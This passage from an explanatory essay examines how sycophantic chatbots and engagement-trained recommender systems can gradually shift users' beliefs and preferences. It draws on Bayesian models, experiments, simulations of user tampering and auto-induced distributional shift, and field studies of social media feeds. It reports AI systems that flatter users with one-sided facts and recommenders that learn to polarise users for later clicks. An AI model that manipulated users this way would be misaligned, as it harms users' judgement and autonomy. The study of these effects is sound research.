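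Let *p*(*h*) be her belief in hypothesis *h* before the reply. The chance that she receives example *d* is *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d*|*h\**) *p*(*h\**), where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h\** she might have stated. By Bayes's rule, her belief afterwards is *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*). Averaged over everything she might have said and heard, it comes to

Σ [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

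The two copies of *p*(*d*) cancel, so the average belief is the same as before the conversation. The same holds for every later round.

If the woman who has quarrelled with her brother is 60% sure he cheated her, and the evidence is as strong as in the previous model, she will hear something that supports the accusation with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Her belief will then rise to 69.2%. Otherwise it will fall to 50%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60%.

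Over many rounds, though, each person's belief moves towards certainty one way or the other. If 1,000 women started out 60% sure that their brothers had cheated them, about 600 would end up almost certain of it and about 400 almost certain that they hadn't. The average would still be 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect. These numbers would be the same whether or not the brothers were honest.

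The average stays exactly the same only because the chatbot draws its examples at random from those that fit her hypothesis, and some of these support the other side. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot always picks the most supportive claim, so the woman's average belief after one fully sycophantic reply would be 61.5%, and a group that already leaned one way would lean further.

People's opinions have spread further apart after real conversations with language models. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 such conversations, averaging ten minutes each, to earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue together. The standard deviation of people's beliefs rose by about 0.1 after the conversations with models but had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly after the conversations with models. These results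 are consistent with individuals moving in different directions, but the comparison cannot separate sycophancy from other possible causes.

### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. The chatbot then showed them another sequence that obeyed the true rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequence.

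| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Someone who suspected "increases by two" would see 8-10-12, a correct example that gives no reason to doubt the guess. Random sequences often broke the pattern people had in mind, so their confidence fell sharply and about five times as many found the rule. Praise does not seem to be the main cause. Another group used a chatbot that was told to make them feel clever but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

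Some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Chatbots that confirmed guesses and those that contradicted them did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This could have distorted the comparison of confidence, though hardly enough to explain the 62-point gap between random sequences and the default. A typical participant also spent just over five minutes on the experiment, working on a puzzle they had no personal stake in. The experiment supports the claim that a chatbot's usual way of choosing examples can make people surer of a wrong idea (premise 2), but it cannot show how much of that confidence remains the next day.

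### What forgetting does to the total

Neither model includes forgetting, and premise 3 depends on it. A simple illustration shows how much it matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each session moves the user by *s* points, and that a fraction *d* of the accumulated shift fades before the next session. The total after session *n* is

*A*ₙ = (1 − *d*) × *A*ₙ₋₁ + *s*

The total stops growing when the amount that fades equals the amount each session adds, which happens at *s*/*d*. Carry-over, as defined earlier, is 1 − *d*. With *s* = 1 point:

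| Sessions | Nothing fades | 5% fades | 50% fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Limit | none | 20 | 2 |

At 50%, a month of daily agreement has barely more effect than five evenings of it. A researcher who tested the user every week would find a lasting difference that appeared early and then stayed the same size. At 5%, the difference would keep growing with each exposure for many weeks. The user, the chatbot and the strength of each conversation could be the same in both cases.

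How far a user's beliefs move also depends on whether the sessions push in the same direction. If every session moves her one point the same way and nothing fades, thirty sessions move her 30 points. If each one-point push is equally likely to go either way, her typical distance from where she began is the square root of 30, or about 5.5 points. After 100 sessions, the distances are 100 points and 10 points. This is why premise 1 requires the tendency to recur, and why a small steady bias can move beliefs further over time than a larger one that keeps changing direction.

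Most chatbots fall between these cases. If each uncritical reply moved the woman one point towards blaming her brother and each of the others moved her one point back, thirty evenings at GPT 4.1 Mini's rate of 73% uncritical replies would move her about 14 points on average. The total would be smaller if a candid reply had more effect than an agreeable one, which may well be the case, particularly if she has come to expect agreement.

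Heavy forgetting makes consistency matter much less. When 5% of the accumulated change in belief fades between sessions, consistent pushes move the belief toward a total change of 20 points, while random pushes typically leave it about 3 points from where it started. When 50% fades, the figures are 2 and 1.2.

### How long does a shift last?

The best measurements of how persuasion fades come from experiments in which a model had instructions to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed a political issue with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 participants after a median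 of ten months. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

Experiments with shorter follow-ups often find no fading, but they could easily have missed it:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured 400 people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect of a conversation was the same after 14 days, but the margin of error would allow for a loss of almost half.
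- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used chatbots that favoured one of two approaches to ethics. After two weeks, about 60 people who had talked to the duty-based chatbot had moved part of the way back. A similar number who had talked to the chatbot that judged actions by their consequences showed no significant change.
- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a slightly larger shift after two weeks than immediately after the conversation, in a sample of about 50.

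If a shift faded at a constant rate and 36% to 42% of it was left after a month, it would lose about 3% of what remained each day. About 65% would be left after two weeks, and experiments of this size could fail to detect that loss. Almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the later experiment found 14%. The two political experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of a shift fades early and the rest lasts much longer.

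For someone who uses a chatbot every day, how much of a shift in belief fades in the first 24 hours matters most, and none of these experiments measured that. At a steady loss of 3% a day, thirty daily one-point shifts would add up to about 20 points. If all of a month's loss instead happened by the next evening and the rest of each shift lasted, the total would be between 11 and 13 points. Either way, a substantial part of the influence would accumulate, which makes premise 3 plausible for daily use. With weekly use, a 3% daily loss would erase about a fifth of the shift between sessions, and the total would never get much above 5 points.

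These calculations take the rate at which a chatbot's persuasion fades and apply it to sycophancy. A persuasive chatbot argues for a position it has been given, and afterwards the person returns to friends, newspapers and habits that supported the old view. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens a view the person already had, so its effect might fade more slowly, but it might also be much smaller to begin with. The calculations also assume that the thirtieth conversation has as much effect as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

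*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides some data for such a test. It contains 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed and how strongly they still held their original view. But the first message of each session included a hidden instruction for the model to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, so the data are better suited to studying repeated debate than repeated agreement.

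### Do people count the same agreement twice?

In both models, the user treats each reply as independent evidence. The replies in the woman's case are not independent, because the chatbot has heard only her side of the story. Its twelfth agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the first. If she counted all twelve as a single piece of evidence, her confidence would rise from 50% to 60% instead of passing 99%.

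People often treat agreement between overlapping sources as separate confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and cites four empirical studies of it. In the paper's model, a person whose information overlaps heavily with an AI system's gains less from its advice and also counts the shared part twice. The overlap is extreme when a chatbot bases its answer on the person's own account.

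Repetition can also raise belief without any reasoning about evidence. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports it in people aged 5 to 80 and for trivia, news headlines, rumours and opinions. Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used up to 27 repetitions and found that statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect even for claims that contradicted people's own views.

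The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that, if so, the effect should weaken over time. Daily conversations would keep the claim familiar, so the woman might believe more firmly in the fraud partly because she has discussed it so often. However, the experiments repeat fixed statements, whereas a chatbot rephrases its agreement every evening, and the participants were not discussing a family quarrel.

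### What if the user hears from other people?

The simulated users learn about the world only from the chatbot, but most real users also have relatives, colleagues and documents. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a true fact from elsewhere has the same effect as an impartial reply, so outside sources in effect lower the share of sycophantic messages. That share has to fall below one in six before even a nearly certain user tends to drift back to the truth. If every chatbot reply were sycophantic, she would need more than five outside facts of equal strength for each reply. One strong piece of evidence could have the same effect as many weaker facts. For example, a bank record that was 130 times more likely if her brother were honest than if he were not would cancel twelve net messages at once.

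*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a belief can settle in either of two stable states. Beyond a critical level, sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial belief. Outside evidence can then reverse the belief only if it is strong and authentic enough to overcome the feedback.

How much protection this offers depends on the subject. Someone with a false belief about vaccines can hardly avoid hearing it contradicted. But few people know what happened to her mother's flat, and she has stopped trusting her brother, who knows the most. If she also talks less to the cousin who takes his side, a growing share of what she hears about the quarrel comes from the chatbot.

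### Do the pushes get weaker?

The effect of each session could shrink over time if repetition bores the user or the remaining arguments don't persuade them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions during long conversations with language models and found that changes became rarer as a conversation went on. From turn 21 onwards, most people kept their position. If conversations on successive evenings follow the same pattern, assuming a constant shift of one point per session greatly overstates the total change.

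Belief change already slows somewhat in the Bayesian models. The first validating message raises a user's confidence from 50% to 60%, while the twelfth raises it by less than half a percentage point. Small changes near certainty can still matter, since someone who is 99% sure may act on a belief that she would have checked at 90%.

In one experiment, the influence of a fixed bias grew with exposure. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of twelve faces and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After answering, participants saw the answer of an AI system and could change their own. The system answered "more sad" about 65% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. The share of "more sad" answers that participants gave before seeing the system's answer rose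 from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

The system was an image classifier that had no aim and did not respond to the participants, but they gradually learned its bias and applied it to faces the system had not yet judged. Their answers stayed below the system's 65%, which may be a natural limit when a bias is fixed. A sycophantic chatbot has no such limit, because the view it supports changes as the user's view does. But the participants had no stake in the faces and little reason to doubt the system, whereas the woman has known her brother all her life.

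## What has recommender-system research shown about influence without foresight?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Researchers asked how these systems might gradually change their users before they asked the same about chatbots, because a recommender scored on clicks can raise its score in two ways. It can get better at predicting what a user will click, or it can change the user so that her clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second effect "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The "distribution" is the mix of users and interests the system deals with, and the shift is "auto-induced" because the system's own choices cause it.

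The incentive to change users is strongest when a system is scored over a long period. YouTube, Meta and other companies have used reinforcement learning to train recommenders for long-run engagement. Changing the user can then raise the score, as it can for a chatbot trained on retention. One proposed fix was to make recommenders myopic, so that they choose each item for its immediate result and ignore later effects on the user. A myopic recommender gets no credit for clicks it might receive next week, so it has no incentive to change the user to get them.

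This remedy resembles the inability argument, since both rely on a lack of foresight for protection. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that removing a system's incentive to do something does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

### Three recommenders and a thousand simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares recommenders with and without foresight. It represents a user's preferences at step *t* as a list of numbers, the vector *u*ₜ, and each item as a vector *x*ₜ of the same length. The user's engagement with an item is *u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the experiment, preferences are represented as directions on a circle, and users engage most with items that point in the same direction as their preferences.

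At each step the recommender offers a selection and the simulated user picks one item, usually one she likes. Her preferences then change according to a rule from economics. She drifts towards tastes that suit what she expects to see, but not so far that she stops enjoying what she likes now. Someone who sees almost nothing but crime dramas, for example, might slowly become a fan of them. Preferences are represented as points on a circle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

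The researchers trained one policy (a rule for choosing what to show) by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A myopic policy maximised engagement only at the current step. A penalised policy also accounted for later steps, but lost points if users' preferences moved away from two reference paths. The table shows the average scores over 1,000 simulated interactions.

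| Users' choices, scored by | Reinforcement learning | Myopic | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Their preferences at the start | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| The preferences a random feed would have given them | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning drove users away from their initial preferences and into one small region. The myopic policy also drove them towards one spot, though less strongly. By the total score, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic policy, and the myopic policy did 40% worse than the penalised one. A company that looked only at engagement (the top row) would rank the three in the opposite order.

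The percentages mean little because they depend on weighting the three rows equally. The researchers also trained the penalised policy on the same three measures they used to score it, so it was bound to do well. The important result is that the myopic policy moved users in a consistent direction at all. Its objective did not include their future preferences, but those preferences adapted to whatever it showed them.

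A system that cannot anticipate how users will change is poorly equipped to avoid changing them, so short-sightedness is not necessarily safe. When Carroll and colleagues also added the penalty to a myopic policy, its total rose from 9.69 to 12.90, still well below the 16.05 of the penalised policy that looked ahead. They describe the penalised myopic policy's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would affect what reinforcement learning learned. They say that not every real setting will have that property. The experiment therefore shows that myopia is not enough to prevent influence, but it cannot measure how far real people's preferences drift.

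### Which changes count as safe?

People's tastes change without any recommender, so a measure of harmful influence needs something to compare against. Carroll and colleagues propose "safe shifts", a short list of changes that a designer is willing to trust. A policy whose users change in some other way is not necessarily harmful, but it deserves a closer look. They measure the difference as

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ − *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

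where E denotes an average and the sum runs over all steps. The first term is how much the user values what she chose, given the preferences she has developed. The second is how much she would have valued the same item if her preferences had followed the safe path. Suppose a man who used to watch cooking and football now watches only videos about political scandals, and enjoys them. If he would have found them tedious with his old tastes, *D* is large.

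Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths for a user's preferences. In one, the initial preferences never change. Taken literally, any new interest would count as damage under this standard, and a system optimised for it would act to keep people from changing, which the researchers say nobody should want.

The other path is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes a person would go through if she could see everything available and had full control over her own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user whose feed is random. But a random feed influences people too. In the simulation, users with random feeds drifted towards the region opposite the one the other recommenders led users to. No recommender had steered this drift, but there is no particular reason to think it was good for them. The list of safe shifts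 is also incomplete, so the method penalises some changes that are harmless or welcome, such as a growing interest in a subject the user is glad to have discovered.

To use the standard before releasing a recommender, a developer must also predict how the recommender would change users. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this on records of what simulated users saw and chose, without access to their actual preferences. The model ranked the policies correctly but underestimated the damage. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the reinforcement-learning policy, compared with a true total of 6.33. For a version of that policy trained entirely inside the model, it estimated 7.17, compared with a true total of 3.36.

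### When does an interest run to an extreme?

The regions that attracted Carroll's simulated users were part of the design. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked a more general question: if a recommender keeps showing someone the same item or kind of item, when does her interest in it grow or shrink without limit? In their simulations, a user's interest *μ* changes after each showing by a small step *δ*:

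*μ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ*ₜ + *δ* if she clicks, and *μ*ₜ − *δ* if she does not

The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−*μ*). When *μ* is 0, she clicks half the time, so steps up and steps down balance on average. When *μ* is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and her interest rises by an average of 0.46*δ* per showing. When *μ* is 3, the figures are 95% and 0.91*δ*. If her interest drops below zero, it keeps falling on average in the same way. As with the woman who grows surer that her brother cheated her, each step makes another in the same direction more likely.

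Jiang and colleagues proved that this can happen under quite mild conditions. Roughly, there must be some level of interest above which it always has a chance of rising further, and below which it always has a chance of falling further. With endless showings, interest will then eventually move any given distance from where it started, though it may come back. It moves away for good if there is also a limit on how much it can change in one step and, at extreme levels, the average change is outward by at least some fixed amount.

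These conditions concern the user, while the recommender controls how quickly her interests change. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. The fastest picked the items for which interest would change most quickly. The next fastest had exact information about the user's current interests and served her favourites. Even a recommender that picked at random pushed interests to extremes, though slowly. So a recommender can speed up the process just by accurately identifying the user's current interests. The researchers suggest limiting how often each item appears, which requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time.

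No real person's interest becomes infinite, and people lose interest in things. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added two kinds of disturbance to a similar model. Random fluctuations in interest did not stop the loop. Occasional resets did limit it. If there is a probability *q* at each step that the user's interest drops back to a fresh starting value, her average interest stays below

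average step × (1/*q* − 1)

With a one-in-ten chance of a reset, for example, the limit is nine average steps. Resets therefore cap the shift, as forgetting did in the previous section's calculation.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a user who moves towards content she likes and away from content she dislikes, in proportion to how strongly she feels about it. With *p*ₜ as the direction of her preferences, *q*ₜ as the direction of the recommended item and *η* as her sensitivity, her next preference is

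*p*ₜ + *η*(*p*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ)*q*ₜ

scaled back to length 1. The product *p*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ is her liking for the item, from −1 to 1. Suppose it starts at 0.10, so she barely likes the item, and *η* is 0.1. If the recommender keeps offering the same item, her liking reaches 0.25 after ten showings, 0.56 after twenty and 0.87 after thirty. The process slows down if she becomes less sensitive over time, but in the version that Dean and Morgenstern analyse she still ends up fully aligned with the item.

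In this model, a recommender can get high ratings by finding something the user mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly, a task Dean and Morgenstern call almost trivial. As in Carroll's simulation, keeping the user's preferences roughly where they started is harder than changing them, so Dean and Morgenstern turn to that problem. Their solution is to recommend a calculated mix of items, which works only if the available content is varied enough and the user's initial preferences are known or can be learned.

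Boredom works against reinforcement. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar, and want something less the more they see of it. Neither their model nor the basic model of Jiang and colleagues includes this effect. A person might tire of a chatbot's praise in the same way, or stop noticing it. We can't use a model that includes only reinforcement to predict which effect would be stronger.

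### How an outer loop can supply the missing foresight

Myopia may not remove a recommender's incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, because the behaviour would raise the score, and one that is hidden, because the learner would never discover this. Changing its users would raise a myopic recommender's future score, but the recommender would not discover that. The researchers asked what could reveal such a hidden incentive to the learner.

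The test was a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point and raises its next score by a full point, whatever it chooses next. A program that maximizes only its current score should defect every time, and standard myopic learners almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. It works as an outer loop around the learners:

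1. Many copies of the learner train side by side, each of them still myopic.
2. At intervals, the procedure compares their latest scores.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, varies some of their settings at random, and starts again.

A learner that happened to cooperate was already benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the procedure compared the learners, so the procedure tended to copy it. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Selection among the learners produced this cooperation without any of them looking ahead, and without any change to the score or the myopic learning rule.

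Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation, using simulated users who became more interested in a topic after being shown an article about it and came back less often if they disliked what they saw. When the researchers added the outer loop, predictions improved faster, users' interests shifted further, and the audience narrowed more quickly towards a single type of reader. This happened only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, the outer loop reduced the shift. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change people, it shows only that an outer loop can amplify the change.

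To hide the incentive again, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would get the benefits of its choices. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level in most cases, but it did not work well in the news simulation. One myopic learning method sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because its last action and its current one happened to match, which it counted as a benefit of cooperating now.

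Companies run something like an outer loop when they try several versions of a product and keep the one that brings the most users back. For a chatbot, this selection could have the same effect as the training on retention described earlier. Krueger and colleagues did not study chatbots, so this extrapolates from their result.

Training a recommender for long-run results can produce behavior closer to a plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on studies of social media, they assumed that seeing the opposing side's content makes people more partisan. They trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. With a left-wing user, the recommender mostly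 learned her preferences in the first quarter. In the second quarter it showed her mainly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. In the second half it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often than she would have at the start.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect what users want. Tampering brought little benefit in the simulation, since a simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source did about as well. Even so, repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy. When users were centrists, whom its recommendations could not polarise, the system just showed them what they liked.

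This recommender gave up clicks in the second quarter to gain more later. In the quarrel over the flat, only the chatbot with a target belief would make a similar sacrifice. Carroll's myopic policy never gives up clicks now for more later, so a search for early sacrifices would detect the tampering recommender but not the myopic one, even though both change their users.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds?

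The researchers built these models on the assumption that recommendations change people. Testing that assumption requires experiments on real users, which have had mixed results so far.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some consenting users from their usual Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). According to a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though users saw a great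 deal of content from like-minded sources.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface. The researchers controlled which videos it recommended, so that some people received increasingly one-sided suggestions. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations does little, but they cannot rule out an effect that takes weeks to build up.

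*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question. Working independently of X, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

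| Change after seven weeks (percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none of those in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switching it on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with, or their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one.

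Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain why, since that comparison included 3,759 people and the one for switching it on only 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence persisted through the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users responded by following conservative activists. They kept following them after returning to a chronological feed, so they kept seeing the posts. If so, the 2020 Facebook and Instagram result is weaker evidence against algorithmic influence than it seemed. An experiment that takes an algorithm away from people who have used it for years may find no effect because the earlier influence continues.

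This form of carry-over does not depend on memory. Suppose the effect existed only in people's minds and faded by 3% a day, roughly the rate for chatbot persuasion in the previous section. Less than a quarter would remain after seven weeks without the algorithm, so opinions should have moved back noticeably. Either the new accounts kept the effect going or the algorithm had never moved these users much. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from those who had kept the default. A chatbot's effect could similarly persist through a user's surroundings, for example if she stopped calling friends who disagreed with her.

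Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after just seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. The study surveyed people's opinions only once, at the end, so it can't show whether the effects grow with longer use. The difference may have appeared in the first week and then stayed the same. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift sooner than party identity, which would explain why only those opinions changed.

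Changing how prominently a feed shows hostile political posts can change polarisation within days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their software used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles, and moved them up or down the feed as people scrolled. This changed how participants felt about the other party, and those who saw fewer such posts felt less hostile. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect people, but because the researchers chose which posts to move, it doesn't show that X's own ranking has this effect.

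The field experiments do not show whether any of this influence was unplanned. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation requires only that the algorithm promotes certain posts and that people follow the accounts that posted them, which can happen without foresight. But they did not test how the algorithm came to favour conservative content, and the preferences of a platform's owners may shape what it promotes. The experiment does show that ordinary use of a ranking system over several weeks can shift some opinions slightly, and that stopping may not reverse the shift.

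### How far does the comparison with chatbots go?

A recommender can choose only from content that already exists. Suppose a woman suspects that her brother cheated her over their mother's flat. No feed contains a post about that dispute, so a feed can hardly make her more certain. A chatbot writes its reply for her, using the details she has just given it, so it can affect private beliefs that a recommender does not.

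This difference also weakens the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose. In their model, a steady supply of new items prevents extremes because each item appears only a limited number of times. Every reply from a chatbot is new, but thirty new replies can all support the same view. But a chatbot could more easily provide the balance that Dean and Morgenstern look for, because it can make the case both for and against her brother in a single answer.

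Even a slanted feed also usually mixes posts from activists, friends, journalists and advertisers, who compete for attention with one another and with everything else the user reads. The experiments changed the proportions of that mix. A conversation with a chatbot has only one other voice, and it responds to what the user has just said. A month of daily conversations is also far longer than the 23 minutes of the YouTube experiments. For both reasons, chatbots could have large effects even though feeds had small ones, but they may not, since a person may discount a single voice that always agrees with her.

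The recommenders in most of these simulations keep learning from the user's clicks, while a chatbot's underlying model usually changes only when its developer updates it. An outer loop like the one in Krueger's experiments would therefore operate between versions of a chatbot, over months, and not within one user's evening. The simpler loop that Jiang and colleagues describe can occur even if the system never learns. The user's interest only has to grow when she likes what she sees, and even random recommendations can start the loop.

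The field experiments also measured a narrower set of outcomes, mostly views on parties, policies and politicians. The concern about chatbots extends to people's confidence in their own judgements, their relationships and their reliance on the chatbot. Party loyalty is probably among the hardest of these to change, so finding no change in it is weak evidence that the others wouldn't change.

The polarisation results are still a problem for the reply. If feeds strengthened whatever each user already believed, as an agreeable chatbot might, Democrats and Republicans should have grown more hostile to each other, but neither the Meta experiment nor the seven-week X study detected this. X's algorithm mainly pushed opinions in one direction. A partial exception is its effect on views of the Trump investigations, which seems to have been concentrated among people who were already his more loyal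 supporters.

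## What happens when people talk to a flattering or affectionate chatbot for weeks?

Experiments on social media feeds are weak evidence about a chatbot that agrees with one person in private. Two teams have run a more direct test. Each gave a chatbot a fixed tendency, one to be affectionate and the other to be agreeable, had people talk to it for weeks, and compared them with people whose chatbot lacked that tendency. It helps to know whether a single conversation has any effect (premise 2) before asking whether the effects of many conversations add up (premise 3).

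### What does one agreeable conversation do?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 leading models with human judgements. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

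The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to the case of the woman and her brother, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used written scenarios. Neither a warm tone nor a claim that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to either rating, so what the reply endorsed seems to matter more than how friendly it sounded.

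None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The one-point difference could therefore mean that approval made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. The two teams asked different questions, but disapproval may account for a good part of the one-point difference.

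Flattery can also harden political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot's one-sided choice of facts changed attitudes, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the Bayesian model in which a chatbot misleads a user by selecting true facts. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what it told them.

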